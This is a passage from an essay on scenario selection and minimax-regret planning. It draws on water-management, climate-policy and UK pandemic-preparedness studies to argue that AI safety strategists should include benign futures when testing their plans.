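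*New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective under a wide range of conditions. It describes ocean desalination, watershed management and groundwater banking as options for futures that need more investment. The basin's managers later went ahead with the projects with the least regret.

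Bloom's 2015 follow-up gives the clearest evidence of what good futures add to such an analysis. He compared adaptive plans with two fixed plans, one to carry out every project and one to keep current management. He measured regret by the volume of water needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. Keeping current management had the highest regret in dry futures, while carrying out every project had the highest in wet futures because it meant overinvesting. The adaptive plans had more balanced regret across wet and dry futures. If Bloom had tested only dry futures, he would have missed the main drawback of carrying out every project.

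### What the planner still has to decide

The Colorado analysts could find that drawback because their ranges included wet futures. RDM doesn't guarantee that favorable futures will be included, because the planner sets the ranges. If an AI safety team's range for alignment difficulty ran only from "hard" to "impossible", the team could test 23,508 futures and alignment would be easy in none of them.

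The planner also has to supply a model. Reclamation already had one for a system of dams and rivers whose operating rules were known. The carbon-tax researchers could at least require theirs to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use. There is no comparable record of what AI safety spending achieves, so a model for AI safety strategy would have to rely much more on judgement. Planners can run several rival models and see whether the choice of strategy changes, but building models is often too expensive for them to use RDM at all.

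Testing more futures does not give planners more strategies to choose from. Bloom found that if there were about a 30% chance of a severe decline in the Colorado River's supply, the projects in the 2012 study would probably be insufficient, and the basin would need more radical options such as water markets and new pricing. The analysis also does not settle who should bear the losses. Western Resource Advocates, a conservation group, says the seven states have been deadlocked for two years over how to share shortages.

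Finally, the planner chooses the threshold for success, and for benign worlds this may matter as much as the ranges. In the foundation's example, Fortify was the only strategy worth at least 35 in all three futures. If the foundation instead required regret of no more than 15, Fortify would fail in the benign future, Harvest would fail in the worst one, and only Mixed would pass in all three.

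## What happened in water studies when the scenarios were changed?

Two teams with the same model can reach different conclusions by running different scenarios through it. Water researchers have measured how much difference this makes. Some kept a list of strategies fixed and checked whether their ranking changed with the scenarios. In the largest of these comparisons, the ranking barely changed. Others changed the scenarios that an algorithm used to design the strategies, and found clear differences.

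### Ranking strategies that already exist

McPhail, Maier and colleagues followed their comparison of decision rules with *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), which they describe as the first systematic measurement of this effect. They used the Lake Problem, the stylised model that Eker and Kwakkel used, in which the town decides how much phosphorus to release in each of 100 years. Polluting is good for the town's economy, but if phosphorus passes a critical threshold, the damage may be irreversible. The town wants a low peak of pollution, as many years as possible below the threshold, and a high economic return. Five things are uncertain: the average natural inflow of phosphorus, how much that inflow varies, how fast the lake removes phosphorus, how fast it recycles it, and how heavily to discount future income.

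An algorithm produced 4,611 strategies for the town. The researchers ran each one in 18,000 scenarios, which gave almost 249 million results, and grouped the scenarios into 300 sets of between 20 and 100. The sets followed three patterns:

- Uniform sets covered the whole range of conditions evenly.
- Targeted sets ran in a line from the worst conditions to the best.
- Diverse sets clustered around four contrasting futures, much as climate studies run many models for each of a few emissions pathways.

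They then scored every strategy on each set with eleven measures of robustness, including maximin, minimax regret and the share of acceptable futures.

Switching between patterns often changed the scores by more than 10%. The diverse sets gave the most distinctive scores, probably because scenarios bunched around four points miss some levels of performance. Adding scenarios to a set made little difference compared with changing where they lay. Scores for economic return were the most stable, since the return varies smoothly with conditions, while pollution can jump when the lake crosses its threshold.

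To find out whether the ranking changed too, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of strategies at a time. If *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, then, when there are no ties,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The study used the tau-b version, which adjusts for ties.

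For example, minimax regret ranks the foundation's three strategies Fortify, Mixed, Harvest when the benign future is left out, and Mixed, Harvest, Fortify when it is included. Of the three pairs, only Mixed and Harvest keep their order, so τ = (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

On the Lake Problem, most values of tau were high. The strategies' scores varied between scenario sets but generally rose and fell together. McPhail and colleagues conclude that planners in this case would reach similar decisions whichever set they used.

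Rankings changed more under measures based on the shape of the spread of results, such as whether they lean towards good or bad outcomes. They also changed more under maximax, which scores a strategy by its best result, when performance was measured as the share of years below the threshold. Almost every strategy reached 100% in some favorable scenario, so nearly all of them tied, and maximax gave planners almost no basis for choosing between them. With so many ties, a single strategy slipping to 99% could distort tau.

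This is the best evidence against the worry about scenario choice, and it deserves some weight. But tau counts every pair of strategies equally, so a change in first place barely affects it. If the best of 4,611 strategies fell to last while the rest kept their order, tau would drop only from 1 to about 0.999. Also, none of the experiment's three patterns deliberately left out favorable conditions, which is the omission at issue here.

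The study's most important limit is that it could not detect bias in the design of strategies, because the algorithm had designed all 4,611 for a single reference scenario. If the foundation had listed only Fortify and Bunker, for example, minimax regret would rank Fortify first with or without the benign future. Tau would be 1, although neither strategy takes much advantage of that future. McPhail and colleagues say their specific results probably apply only to this case, and they suggest repeating the analysis with other lists of strategies.

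### A case in which the ranking reversed

Scenario choice can matter more when the strategies differ in kind. *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) compared two thirty-year plans for Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. The static master plan opens a new runway in 2020 and moves up to 70,000 flights a year to two smaller airports, regardless of demand. The adaptive plan prepares the same measures but starts them only when traffic reaches set levels. Construction of the runway starts when traffic passes 450,000 flights a year, and flights begin to move as traffic approaches 510,000. The adaptive plan also limits take-off and landing slots if the area affected by noise grows by 20%, and releases more slots if that area shrinks by 20%.

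The researchers drew 40 combinations of assumptions about population, technology and weather, and ran each plan 50 times on every combination, each time with a different random path for demand. After thirty years, the noisy area ranged from 2.4 to 44.2 square kilometres under the master plan and from 6.7 to 37.8 under the adaptive plan. The adaptive plan avoided the worst results but also missed some of the best. It also turned away more traffic because its noise limits restricted growth, up to about 948,000 flights over the period compared with 540,000 under the master plan. The comparison left out the costs of both plans.

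A later version of the study, published in 2012, varied the range of futures. According to McPhail and colleagues, the static plan did better when the scenarios covered a narrow range of demand, and the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide. With only two plans, reversing their order changes tau from 1 to −1. McPhail and colleagues report a similar pattern in a 2019 simulation by Phadnis of four ways for competing businesses to make decisions, in which the best approach depended on whether the range of future conditions was narrow or wide.

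The reason is probably that flexibility causes delay. The adaptive plan's runway opens five years after the trigger, and that wait is worthwhile only if demand might have developed differently. A planner who considers a narrow range of futures will therefore tend to undervalue flexibility. Two-case planning for AI uses a range that is narrow on one side, because it runs from the expected future to the worst one and includes nothing better. The airport study did not test a one-sided range, however, so it supports the general point about narrow ranges but not the specific point about leaving out good futures.

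### Designing rules for California's reservoirs

The most detailed experiment on scenario design concerns Shasta, Oroville and Folsom, three large reservoirs in northern California that together hold 9 million acre-feet. Their operators have to leave room for winter floods and still store enough water for dry summers. In this experiment, a strategy is a set of rules for how much water to release, based on the season, the amount in storage and the forecast.

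Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, asked which climate scenarios produce the best rules. Following a procedure from machine learning, they had an algorithm search for rules that do well in one group of scenarios, the training set. They then tried those rules on a test set, which played no part in the search. Good results on the training set prove little, because the rules may work only in those scenarios.

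The study used 97 scenarios from 31 climate models. By the end of the century, annual river flow ranged from about 50% below to 50% above its historical level, while snowpack declined in every scenario. The algorithm could adjust 34 numbers in the operating rules and optimized them for five goals: limiting floods, keeping water in storage at the end of the year, letting enough fresh water flow out through the Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta, exporting water to the south, and generating hydropower.

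The researchers introduced a new scenario property called baseline regret. For each scenario, they recorded how the existing operating rules performed, then had the algorithm find the best rules for that scenario alone, as though the operators had known exactly what was coming. Baseline regret is the gap between the two results. With five goals, they measured this gap as a volume rather than a simple difference. They kept the strategy fixed and used regret to choose among scenarios, whereas minimax regret uses it to choose among strategies.

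The researchers then used the k-means algorithm to group the 97 scenarios into three clusters by similarity in river flow, snowpack and baseline regret. They split each cluster at random into roughly equal halves.

| Cluster | Training scenarios | Test scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-regret | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Low-regret wet | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| Low-regret dry | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| All | 50 | 47 | 97 |

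The high-regret cluster contained both wet and dry scenarios, with flows and snowpack spread across their ranges. Total rainfall was therefore a poor predictor of whether the existing rules suited a scenario.

The researchers trained rules on seven sets of scenarios: each of the three training groups alone, each pair, and all three together. They tested the rules from each set on each cluster's test scenarios and on all 47 test scenarios at once, making 28 combinations. They scored the rules by the share of the possible improvement they achieved. With a single goal, if the existing rules scored 60 in some scenario and the best possible rules scored 90, new rules that scored 84 would gain 24 of a possible 30 points, or 80%. Only rules that beat the existing ones in every test scenario counted.

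They used the Mann-Whitney U test to decide whether one training set was better than another. The test pools two groups of scores, ranks them from lowest to highest, and checks whether one group's ranks are higher than chance would easily explain. They used the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Test scenarios | Best training sets | Worst training sets |
|---|---|---|
| High-regret | High-regret alone; all scenarios | Not singled out |
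| Low-regret wet | High-regret with low-regret wet | Low-regret dry, alone or with high-regret |
| Low-regret dry | Low-regret dry, alone or with high-regret | Low-regret wet, alone or with high-regret |
| All 47 | High-regret alone; all scenarios | The three sets with no high-regret scenarios |

Differences in performance were smallest across all 47 test scenarios, where most pairwise tests found nothing significant. Even there, training on the 13 high-regret scenarios beat training on the 37 low-regret ones, although those 37 covered a similar range of flow and snowpack. The tests found no significant difference between training on the 13 and training on all 50, though with so few test scenarios this doesn't prove that there was none. Training on the 13 took about 9,700 hours of computing instead of 24,500, including the time spent calculating baseline regret.

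The results for wet futures come closest in this literature to measuring what happens when designers leave out one side of the range. Rules did worst in low-regret wet futures when their training included low-regret dry scenarios but no low-regret wet ones. The best mix for those futures included wet scenarios as well as high-regret ones. Likewise, training on low-regret wet scenarios without low-regret dry ones produced the worst rules for dry futures. The wet result can be read as an argument for including good futures, but by the same reasoning the dry result is a warning that including them can make a strategy worse in bad ones.

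This trade-off was weaker for high-regret scenarios. Adding them to either low-regret group improved, or at least did not harm, the results in the kind of future that group represented. The researchers suggest that high-regret scenarios vary more from year to year and contain a wider variety of extreme events. The resulting rules all held back water within the year. Snow used to store water until late spring, and as it melts earlier, reservoirs have to store some of that water instead, whether the year as a whole is wet or dry.

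High-regret training sets were also the most diverse, mainly because of a few outliers, so diversity may explain part of their success. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt it is the whole explanation. The scoring also magnifies failures in low-regret futures because it measures the share of the possible improvement that new rules achieve. Rules that achieve 20% of it forgo 4 points when 5 are available and 24 points when 30 are available. Poor scores in low-regret wet futures may therefore represent fairly small losses.

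### When a few bad scenarios dominate the search

A search that includes good futures can still favor strategies that help mainly in bad ones. Suppose strategy A beats strategy B by 2 points in each of nine futures, and B beats A by 30 in the tenth, a bad one. A planner who weights all ten equally will choose B, since 30 is more than 18. That is reasonable if the tenth future is as likely as each of the others, but under deep uncertainty the planner has no basis for assuming that.

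*Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, the study of reservoir designs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, points out that most measures of robustness are sensitive to the scenarios in which a system performs poorly. A minority of unfavorable climate scenarios can therefore strongly influence the result. The study adds that the differences between its designs matter most when decision-makers disagree about which climate scenarios to take seriously. AI safety funders likewise disagree about which AI scenarios to take seriously.

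Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues compared two search methods in *Solving the robustness puzzle* (2025) to see how scenarios interact with the method used. One method designs strategies for each scenario separately, then scores them across all the scenarios. The other searches directly for the strategies with the best score across all of them. The researchers applied both methods to a hypothetical dam on the upper Adelaide River in northern Australia and to Lake Como in Italy, using six measures of robustness. Each case had a set of similar scenarios, covering the 2030s, and a set of diverse scenarios, covering the 2080s.

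With similar scenarios at the Australian dam, the two methods gave almost the same robustness scores. With diverse ones, the direct search did much better at keeping the reservoir above its minimum level, though not noticeably better at meeting demand. With diverse scenarios at Lake Como, the direct search improved flood control and the prevention of low water but made shortages downstream worse. The researchers suggest that a few extreme scenarios may have influenced the search disproportionately, and they also point to the conflict between the lake's three goals. Since they did not rerun the search without the extreme scenarios, it's unclear how much each contributed.

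The same study found a clearer result with a measure called undesirable deviations, which adds up how far a strategy falls below its own median result in its worse scenarios. When the algorithm searched for strategies that scored well on this measure, it found rules under which the Australian dam failed to meet demand almost all the time. These rules scored almost perfectly because the dam did about equally badly in every scenario, so its results never fell far below their median. Choosing strategies by a robustness measure that rewards only consistency can therefore mean giving up the benefits of a good future.

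In their work on the lake problem, Eker and Kwakkel compared searching for strategies in several bad but varied scenarios with searching in randomly chosen ones. They began with 2,500 scenarios and kept the 206 in which all four outcomes (peak pollution, economic return, years below the threshold and the frequency of abrupt policy changes) were in the worse half of their range. They then used a computer to check about 72 million possible groups of four and find the most varied one. As a control, they drew another four scenarios at random from the original 2,500, which could include good conditions.

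The researchers designed strategies for each group of scenarios and kept those that held the lake below its threshold more than 80% of the time. This left 37 strategies from the carefully chosen bad scenarios and 53 from the random ones. They then tested these strategies across 1,000 scenarios. One strategy from each group was in the better half on all four goals when the measure rewarded a good and steady average, and two from each group were when the measure was maximum regret. Both groups therefore produced the same number of such strategies, though the proportion was slightly higher for the carefully chosen scenarios.

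Concentrating on bad scenarios neither helped nor harmed much on this problem. Eker and Kwakkel attribute this to features of the lake model, in which the town's own pollution affects the outcome more than the uncertain conditions do. They also could not find a simple relationship between how bad a scenario was and what kind of strategies it produced. The strategies for one of the worst of their four scenarios closely resembled those for the best. This counts against assuming that leaving out good futures always distorts design, since it can do so only where good and bad futures call for different actions.

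### No sample of futures is neutral

Planners can try to avoid the problem by drawing futures evenly from the whole range, which they call a scenario-neutral approach. Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, using the upstream part of the Colorado River basin that lies in the state of Colorado. Hundreds of farms, towns and other users hold rights to the water there, and older rights generally take priority.

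The researchers sampled river conditions in four ways: evenly around recent history, according to climate projections, from reconstructions of the river's distant past, and evenly over a range wide enough to include the other three. For each sample, they identified which uncertain factors contributed most to shortages and ranked water users by their ability to withstand them. Both results differed between samples. The earth-science magazine Eos reported that the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of which factors to monitor could vary starkly.

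These rankings are of water users, whereas McPhail's team ranked strategies, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Changing the scenarios can change which users appear to be in danger without changing the order of the strategies. If that affects which problems planners try to solve, it will also affect which strategies they think up.

Sampling futures evenly depends on two assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is the scale used to space them. Suppose an AI safety team believes that solving alignment could take anywhere from 1 to 100 years of work. If the team samples evenly by years, alignment will be easy, taking less than 10 years, in about 9% of its futures. If it samples evenly by order of magnitude, so that 1 to 10 years gets as many futures as 10 to 100, that share will be 50%.

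The other assumption is that the factors vary independently. Suppose the team gives alignment, timing and institutions an equal chance of turning out better or worse than expected. If the three are independent, all of them turn out better in one future out of eight. But if slow progress also gives researchers and governments time to improve alignment and institutions, good outcomes will tend to occur together, and the proportion could approach one in two. Assuming independence may therefore make futures that are good on all three factors, or bad on all three, look rarer than they are.

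Reed, a co-author of the Colorado study, concludes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore such problems, and recommends that planners vary the sampling plan itself. For AI safety, this would mean repeating an analysis with several samples, including at least one from someone who expects things to go well, and reporting which conclusions hold across all of them. This takes little extra work once a model exists. The parties also wouldn't have to agree on which sample is correct, which they probably couldn't do.

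### Choosing scenarios by regret instead of severity

The California experiment suggests choosing scenarios by regret, meaning how much the current strategy would forgo in each future. People who can examine only a few scenarios usually add the frightening ones first. Cohen and colleagues did not directly compare choosing by regret with choosing the most severe scenarios, so the preference for regret is an inference. It seems reasonable because rules trained on high-regret scenarios, wet and dry together, performed better overall than rules trained on the low-regret dry scenarios.

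Applied to the foundation's example, the test gives different answers depending on what the foundation is already doing.

| Current strategy | Regret in benign future | Regret in most likely future | Regret in worst future | Scenario to add first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortify | 40 | 0 | 0 | Benign |
| Harvest | 0 | 5 | 25 | Worst |
| Mixed | 15 | 2 | 7 | Benign |

Choosing by severity would select the worst future in all three rows. Choosing by regret has no built-in preference for good or bad futures, since a cautious foundation would examine good ones and an optimistic foundation would examine bad ones. If everything in the worst future mattered ten times as much, Mixed would have a regret of 70 there, and a foundation following it would examine that future first. Fortify would still have no regret there, so a foundation following it would gain nothing by studying that future further.

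This works only if the planner has designed a good strategy for each future, because regret measures a strategy only against the others on the list. Cohen and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the 97 scenarios. An AI safety funder would need at least a rough sketch of the best programme for each future.

Adding the wrong scenarios can harm AI safety strategy too. In California, adding low-regret wet scenarios, in which the existing rules already did nearly as well as possible, made the rules worse in dry futures. The AI counterpart would be a future that goes well under every strategy. Planners would learn little from it, and designing for it could weaken a strategy in other futures. A benign future belongs in the analysis when some available strategy would do much better in it than the current one.

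A wet future doesn't correspond to a benign world, which is by definition better than the planner expected. More water fills reservoirs but can also cause floods, and the California operators lose some of the benefit because the snow melts too early. Under the existing rules, the reservoirs ran low in the irrigation season even in wetter years. Wet and dry futures thus pose different problems. The experiment shows that rules trained for one kind of future can do badly in another, but it doesn't show what planners lose by ignoring futures that are simply better.

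Operating rules are also easier to correct than most AI safety investments. If the climate turns out wetter than expected, operators can change how they release water from the same reservoirs the following season. A funder who discovers in 2035 that alignment was easy cannot go back and prepare to use aligned AI. This could make regret in benign worlds larger for AI than the water studies suggest, but nobody has measured it.

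Slow AI progress may be the closest equivalent to a wet year, because the extra time could come with a greater risk of conflict. A planner who has labelled the scenario "benign" may never check whether it is. The planner could calculate each strategy's regret in that scenario without labelling it, which would show whether the extra time is worth anything and which strategies can use it.

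## Do climate studies that minimise regret favour caution?

In climate policy, as in AI safety but not in reservoir management, governments have to pay now to prevent a harm of unknown size. A country that cuts its emissions quickly will have wasted much of the money if warming does little damage, while one that cuts slowly will have spent too little if the damage is severe. Economists have used regret to compare these two mistakes.

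### A hundred models of the climate and the economy

Economists use integrated assessment models, which join a simple model of the climate to one of the economy, to look for the best emissions policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, from July 2026, built 100 of these models from published parts, using every combination of five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

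They found the best policy for each model, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 models. Good futures therefore influenced both the policies and the tests. Some models had mild damage from warming, for example, and one projection described a world already moving towards sustainability.

The policy that minimises maximum regret brings carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies reach zero later, and 30% do so only after 2100. Peak warming under the selected policy ranged from 1.8°C to 2.6°C depending on the model, whereas it reached 5°C across all 10,000 pairings of policy and model. Most candidates cut emissions quickly until 2030, so the choice of model mainly affects what to do after that.

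The researchers also designed a policy to maximise average welfare across the 100 models, giving each equal weight. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret policy, and they attribute the delay to the change of decision rule. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their report that the candidate with the lowest *average* regret reaches zero in 2050. The best attainable welfare in each future is the same whichever policy a planner picks, so within any one list of candidates, the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare.

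The researchers chose the low-regret policies from the 100 candidates, each designed for a single model, but designed the equal-weights policy for all the models at once. Much of the thirty-year gap may therefore come from the lack of compromise policies among the candidates. Searching all possible policies for the lowest maximum regret might produce a slower or faster path.

### Which mistake costs more

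The study's explanation for why regret favours fast cuts is more convincing. The researchers compared each policy's total emissions with the best total for the future in which they tested it. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting that much too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. For scale, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) projects that countries will emit about one and a half times those 500 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100 if they keep their 2025 climate policies.

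The highest regrets came mostly from models in which warming slows economic growth, because those losses compound. An economy that grows by 1.5% a year instead of 2% is about 39% smaller after a century. Policies designed for an optimistic projection of emissions also did badly when that projection was wrong.

However, the study explored the costs of cutting emissions less thoroughly than the damage from warming. Its two cost estimates came from the same model, one assuming that the world could start removing more carbon than it emits after 2050 and the other only after 2100. The researchers varied other cost assumptions but averaged over them, so they never separately examined a future in which cuts are exceptionally expensive, where fast cuts would probably cause the most regret. They acknowledge that they had few cost estimates. They also tried giving less weight to the welfare of later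 generations, which generally made the policies less strict but did not remove the imbalance in regret.

A simple invented example shows why the imbalance matters so much. Suppose the right amount of effort against some danger lies between 0, in the most benign future, and 10, in the worst. The planner has to choose one level, *x*. Each unit of excess effort costs *a*, and each unit of shortfall costs *b*. The largest possible regret from excess is *ax*, and the largest from shortfall is *b*(10 − *x*). Minimax regret makes these equal, so

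*x* = 10*b* / (*a* + *b*).

If the planner leaves out every future that needs less than 5 units, the choice becomes (5*a* + 10*b*) / (*a* + *b*).

| Cost of shortfall relative to excess (*b*/*a*) | Choice, all futures | Choice, good futures left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 15 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

Leaving out the good futures always raises effort, but by 4 units in the first row and only 0.3 in the last. A planner can include every good future and still prepare almost fully for the bad ones, if too little effort is sufficiently worse than too much.

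The result also depends on how quickly the losses grow. If both losses grew with the square of the error, the choice at a ratio of 4 would fall from 8 to about 6.7, because large excesses would also cause greater losses.

### Other results from climate economics

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a survey by Cai (2025), describes maximin decisions as "often too conservative" and minimax regret as less so. One of the regret studies it lists examines research to raise farm productivity under uncertainty about population, income and other long-term trends. The study's title states its conclusion: "Agricultural research spending must increase in light of future uncertainties".

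Planners who maximise expected welfare can also favour caution. Cai reports a model in which five interacting tipping points, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, raised the initial estimate of the harm from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide nearly eightfold. In related models with a single tipping point, the estimate drops sharply once that point is passed, because it can no longer be prevented.

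Uncertainty doesn't always favour caution, though. When Cai and colleagues modelled long-run economic growth as uncertain, greater aversion to risk raised or lowered the estimated harm from emissions, depending on how willing people were to shift consumption between periods.

### A threshold that nobody can locate

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied what to do when a small step too far could cause lasting damage and nobody knows where the limit is. They used an earlier version of the lake problem, in which the town gets good information about the pollution threshold only as it comes close to it. They compared maximising expected value, following the precautionary principle, and three robust approaches:

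- giving up some expected performance to depend less on assumptions
- doing acceptably well across a wide range of futures
- keeping options open.

The three robust approaches favoured similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and the planner has enough options. They also argued that robust approaches keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while fixing some of its shortcomings.

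*Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise from ENGS 199.20, repeats part of the comparison with two plans. The growth plan is best if the town fully trusts a scientific estimate that the threshold is about 0.8. The cautious plan allows very little pollution at first. The table shows each plan's value to the town over a century, with regret in brackets.

| | Threshold is low (0.3) | Threshold is high (0.9) |
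|---|---|---|
| Growth plan | −311 (293) | 15 (0) |
| Cautious plan | −17 (0) | 7 (8) |

If these were the only two possibilities, the growth plan would have the lower expected regret only if the town were more than 97% sure that the threshold was high. The table includes the benign future, where the growth plan is worth twice as much, but the gain is only 8 points. This follows from the assumption that a cloudy lake loses the town 10 points a year, while the growth plan's initial pollution earns it 0.31. The instructor could not fully reproduce the original results, so the exact figures matter less than the imbalance between them.

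### When a worst case passed for the expected one

Regret calculations also depend on whether the extreme futures are plausible, which climate researchers have debated for years. RCP8.5, which dates from 2011, was the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases. It assumed no climate policy and sat at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) recount in *Factcheck* that some research papers nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing more. Detlef van Vuuren, a leading developer of emissions scenarios, told them it had "never been a likely outcome".

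Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" could easily have misled a coastal city planning its sea defences. Hausfather estimates that its successor, SSP5-8.5, leads to about 4.7°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.9°C under current policies. A city that took "business as usual" as its most likely case and then added a worst case would have tested its defences against two very similar scenarios.

Critics focused on RCP8.5's assumption that coal use would grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which two scientists called "exceptionally unlikely" in 2017. Emissions growth also flattened after the early 2010s, and for the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle pathway.

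Defenders of RCP8.5 reply that it was plausible when researchers created it, since coal use had risen by nearly 50% in the previous decade. They add that some risks appear only at high levels of warming. They also argue that warming could release additional carbon dioxide and methane from natural sources, so lower human emissions might have a larger effect than expected. These are good reasons to use RCP8.5 as a stress test, but they don't justify presenting it as a forecast.

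Hausfather estimates that real progress accounts for about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never particularly likely. Anyone who took it for a forecast would overestimate how much climate policy and cheap renewable energy have achieved.

The confusion also had political consequences. In May 2025, a US executive order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. A year later, President Trump claimed that the UN's climate panel had admitted its projections were wrong, although the panel had neither created the scenario nor made that admission. Lost credibility is one harm of exaggerating the expected case, and the regret calculations described here leave it out.

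### New limits at both ends

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 have become "implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. They also drop many of the old low pathways, which required emissions to fall faster in the 2020s than they have. They intend the highest new scenario to be "as high as plausible" and the lowest "as low as plausible".

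Applying the same standard to both ends of the scenario range lowered the top much more than it raised the bottom. Hausfather's central estimates of warming in 2100 are 3.3°C for the highest scenario, down from 4.7°C in the previous set, and 1.6°C for the lowest, up from 1.5°C. But the climate could respond more strongly than expected, and *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a statement from the scenario modellers' association IAMC, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

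Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement and give no probabilities. They also warn against treating the medium scenario, which extends current policies, as the most likely one. These precautions may not prevent the old mistake from recurring. In *Fool Us Once*, Pielke (2026) accuses climate advocates of using the new scenarios to "smuggle" RCP8.5 back into the debate.

The new limits also matter for the 100-model study, which took its five emissions projections from the older set. One is the fossil-fuelled storyline behind SSP5-8.5, without any climate policy. The researchers say their selected policy guards against high emissions combined with high damage, so an implausible projection could make very fast cuts look more necessary than they are. However, SSP5-8.5 became implausible partly because of climate policy, which a no-policy projection deliberately leaves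 out. But cheaper renewable energy would lower emissions even without a policy, so the projection may still be too high. Repeating the regret calculation without it would show how much the case for reaching zero by 2050 depends on that storyline.

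## What happened when governments prepared for one bad case?

Climate economists can test a policy in hundreds of simulated futures, but a real government decision plays out only once, and nobody can observe how the other options would have turned out. Real cases also tend to attract attention because something went wrong. Britain held a public inquiry into its pandemic planning after Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people there, whereas a worst-case plan that fits the disaster that follows rarely gets an inquiry. These examples can show how preparing for one bad case causes trouble, but not how often.

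### Britain's influenza plan

Before 2020, British officials described each major risk by a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of that risk. The 2019 risk assessment had two such scenarios for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that made 32.8 million people ill and killed 820,000, and an outbreak of any other new disease that made 2,000 people ill and killed 200. Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in several countries in 2002 and 2003, and assumed that basic contact tracing would control it.

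Covid-19 fell between the two, as a coronavirus that spread as widely as pandemic influenza. It killed between 0.5% and 1% of those known to have it, whereas the influenza plan assumed that 2.5% of people with symptoms would die. Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into Covid-19, criticised officials in its first findings, *Module 1 report* (2024), for relying too much on the influenza scenario. Their only plan for an outbreak on that scale was the UK Government's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011), which they had never revised and believed they could adapt to other diseases.

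For health workers, the influenza programme mainly bought protective equipment. According to *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, the stockpile held about 400 million items in January 2020, against an estimated requirement of 760 million. A second stockpile, built in case Britain left the European Union without a deal, was almost entirely gloves.

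| Item | Influenza requirement (millions) | Influenza stockpile (millions) | Days both stockpiles would last against Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirator masks | 26.1 | 26.3 | 67 |
| Face masks | 153.9 | 156.3 | 41 |
| Gloves | 359.9 | 85.9 | 17 |
| Aprons | 160.6 | 104.6 | 7 |
| Gowns | 19.3 | 0 | 0 |

The real position was slightly worse, because the stockpiles had to serve the whole UK and the requirements cover only England. In June 2019, advisers had recommended adding gowns, but officials were still working out which ones to buy.

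Between February and July 2020, the government spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of equipment, which would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. It bought about 42 times as many items as the influenza programme required, and had distributed only 2.6 billion of them by the end of July. No plausible plan would have stored 32 billion items in advance, so the extra £10 billion is not a measure of what choosing the wrong scenario cost.

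### What the plan left out

Britain had no system for testing, contact tracing or quarantine that it could scale up for a pandemic, and no comprehensive plan for health controls at its borders. Public Health England, the agency responsible, expected to deal with at most a few hundred cases of dangerous diseases other than influenza. England's four specialist centres for airborne diseases of this kind routinely provided eight beds in total.

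Officials had come close to finding the gap in February 2016, when they held an exercise on MERS, another coronavirus, which had caused a major outbreak in South Korea the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing on the South Korean response and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department had completed neither when Covid-19 arrived. It had also suspended separate work on how East Asian countries used quarantine, because staff had other priorities.

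South Korea and Taiwan had prepared to contain a new virus after their experience of MERS and SARS. In early 2020, both quickly expanded testing and isolated people who might be infectious. Hallett heard evidence that such measures, combined with early border restrictions and local lockdowns, could contain a virus like Covid-19 until a vaccine was available. British planners therefore had examples to study, though the measures might not have worked as well in Britain.

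### How assuming the worst made prevention look pointless

The figure of 820,000 deaths was an estimate of how many people influenza would kill if nobody slowed it down. Officials left out countermeasures because they could not predict how well these would work against an unknown virus, and the 2019 assessment acknowledged this. But they then planned as though that many deaths were inevitable. The 2011 strategy assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible and that local restrictions could not be relied on to buy time.

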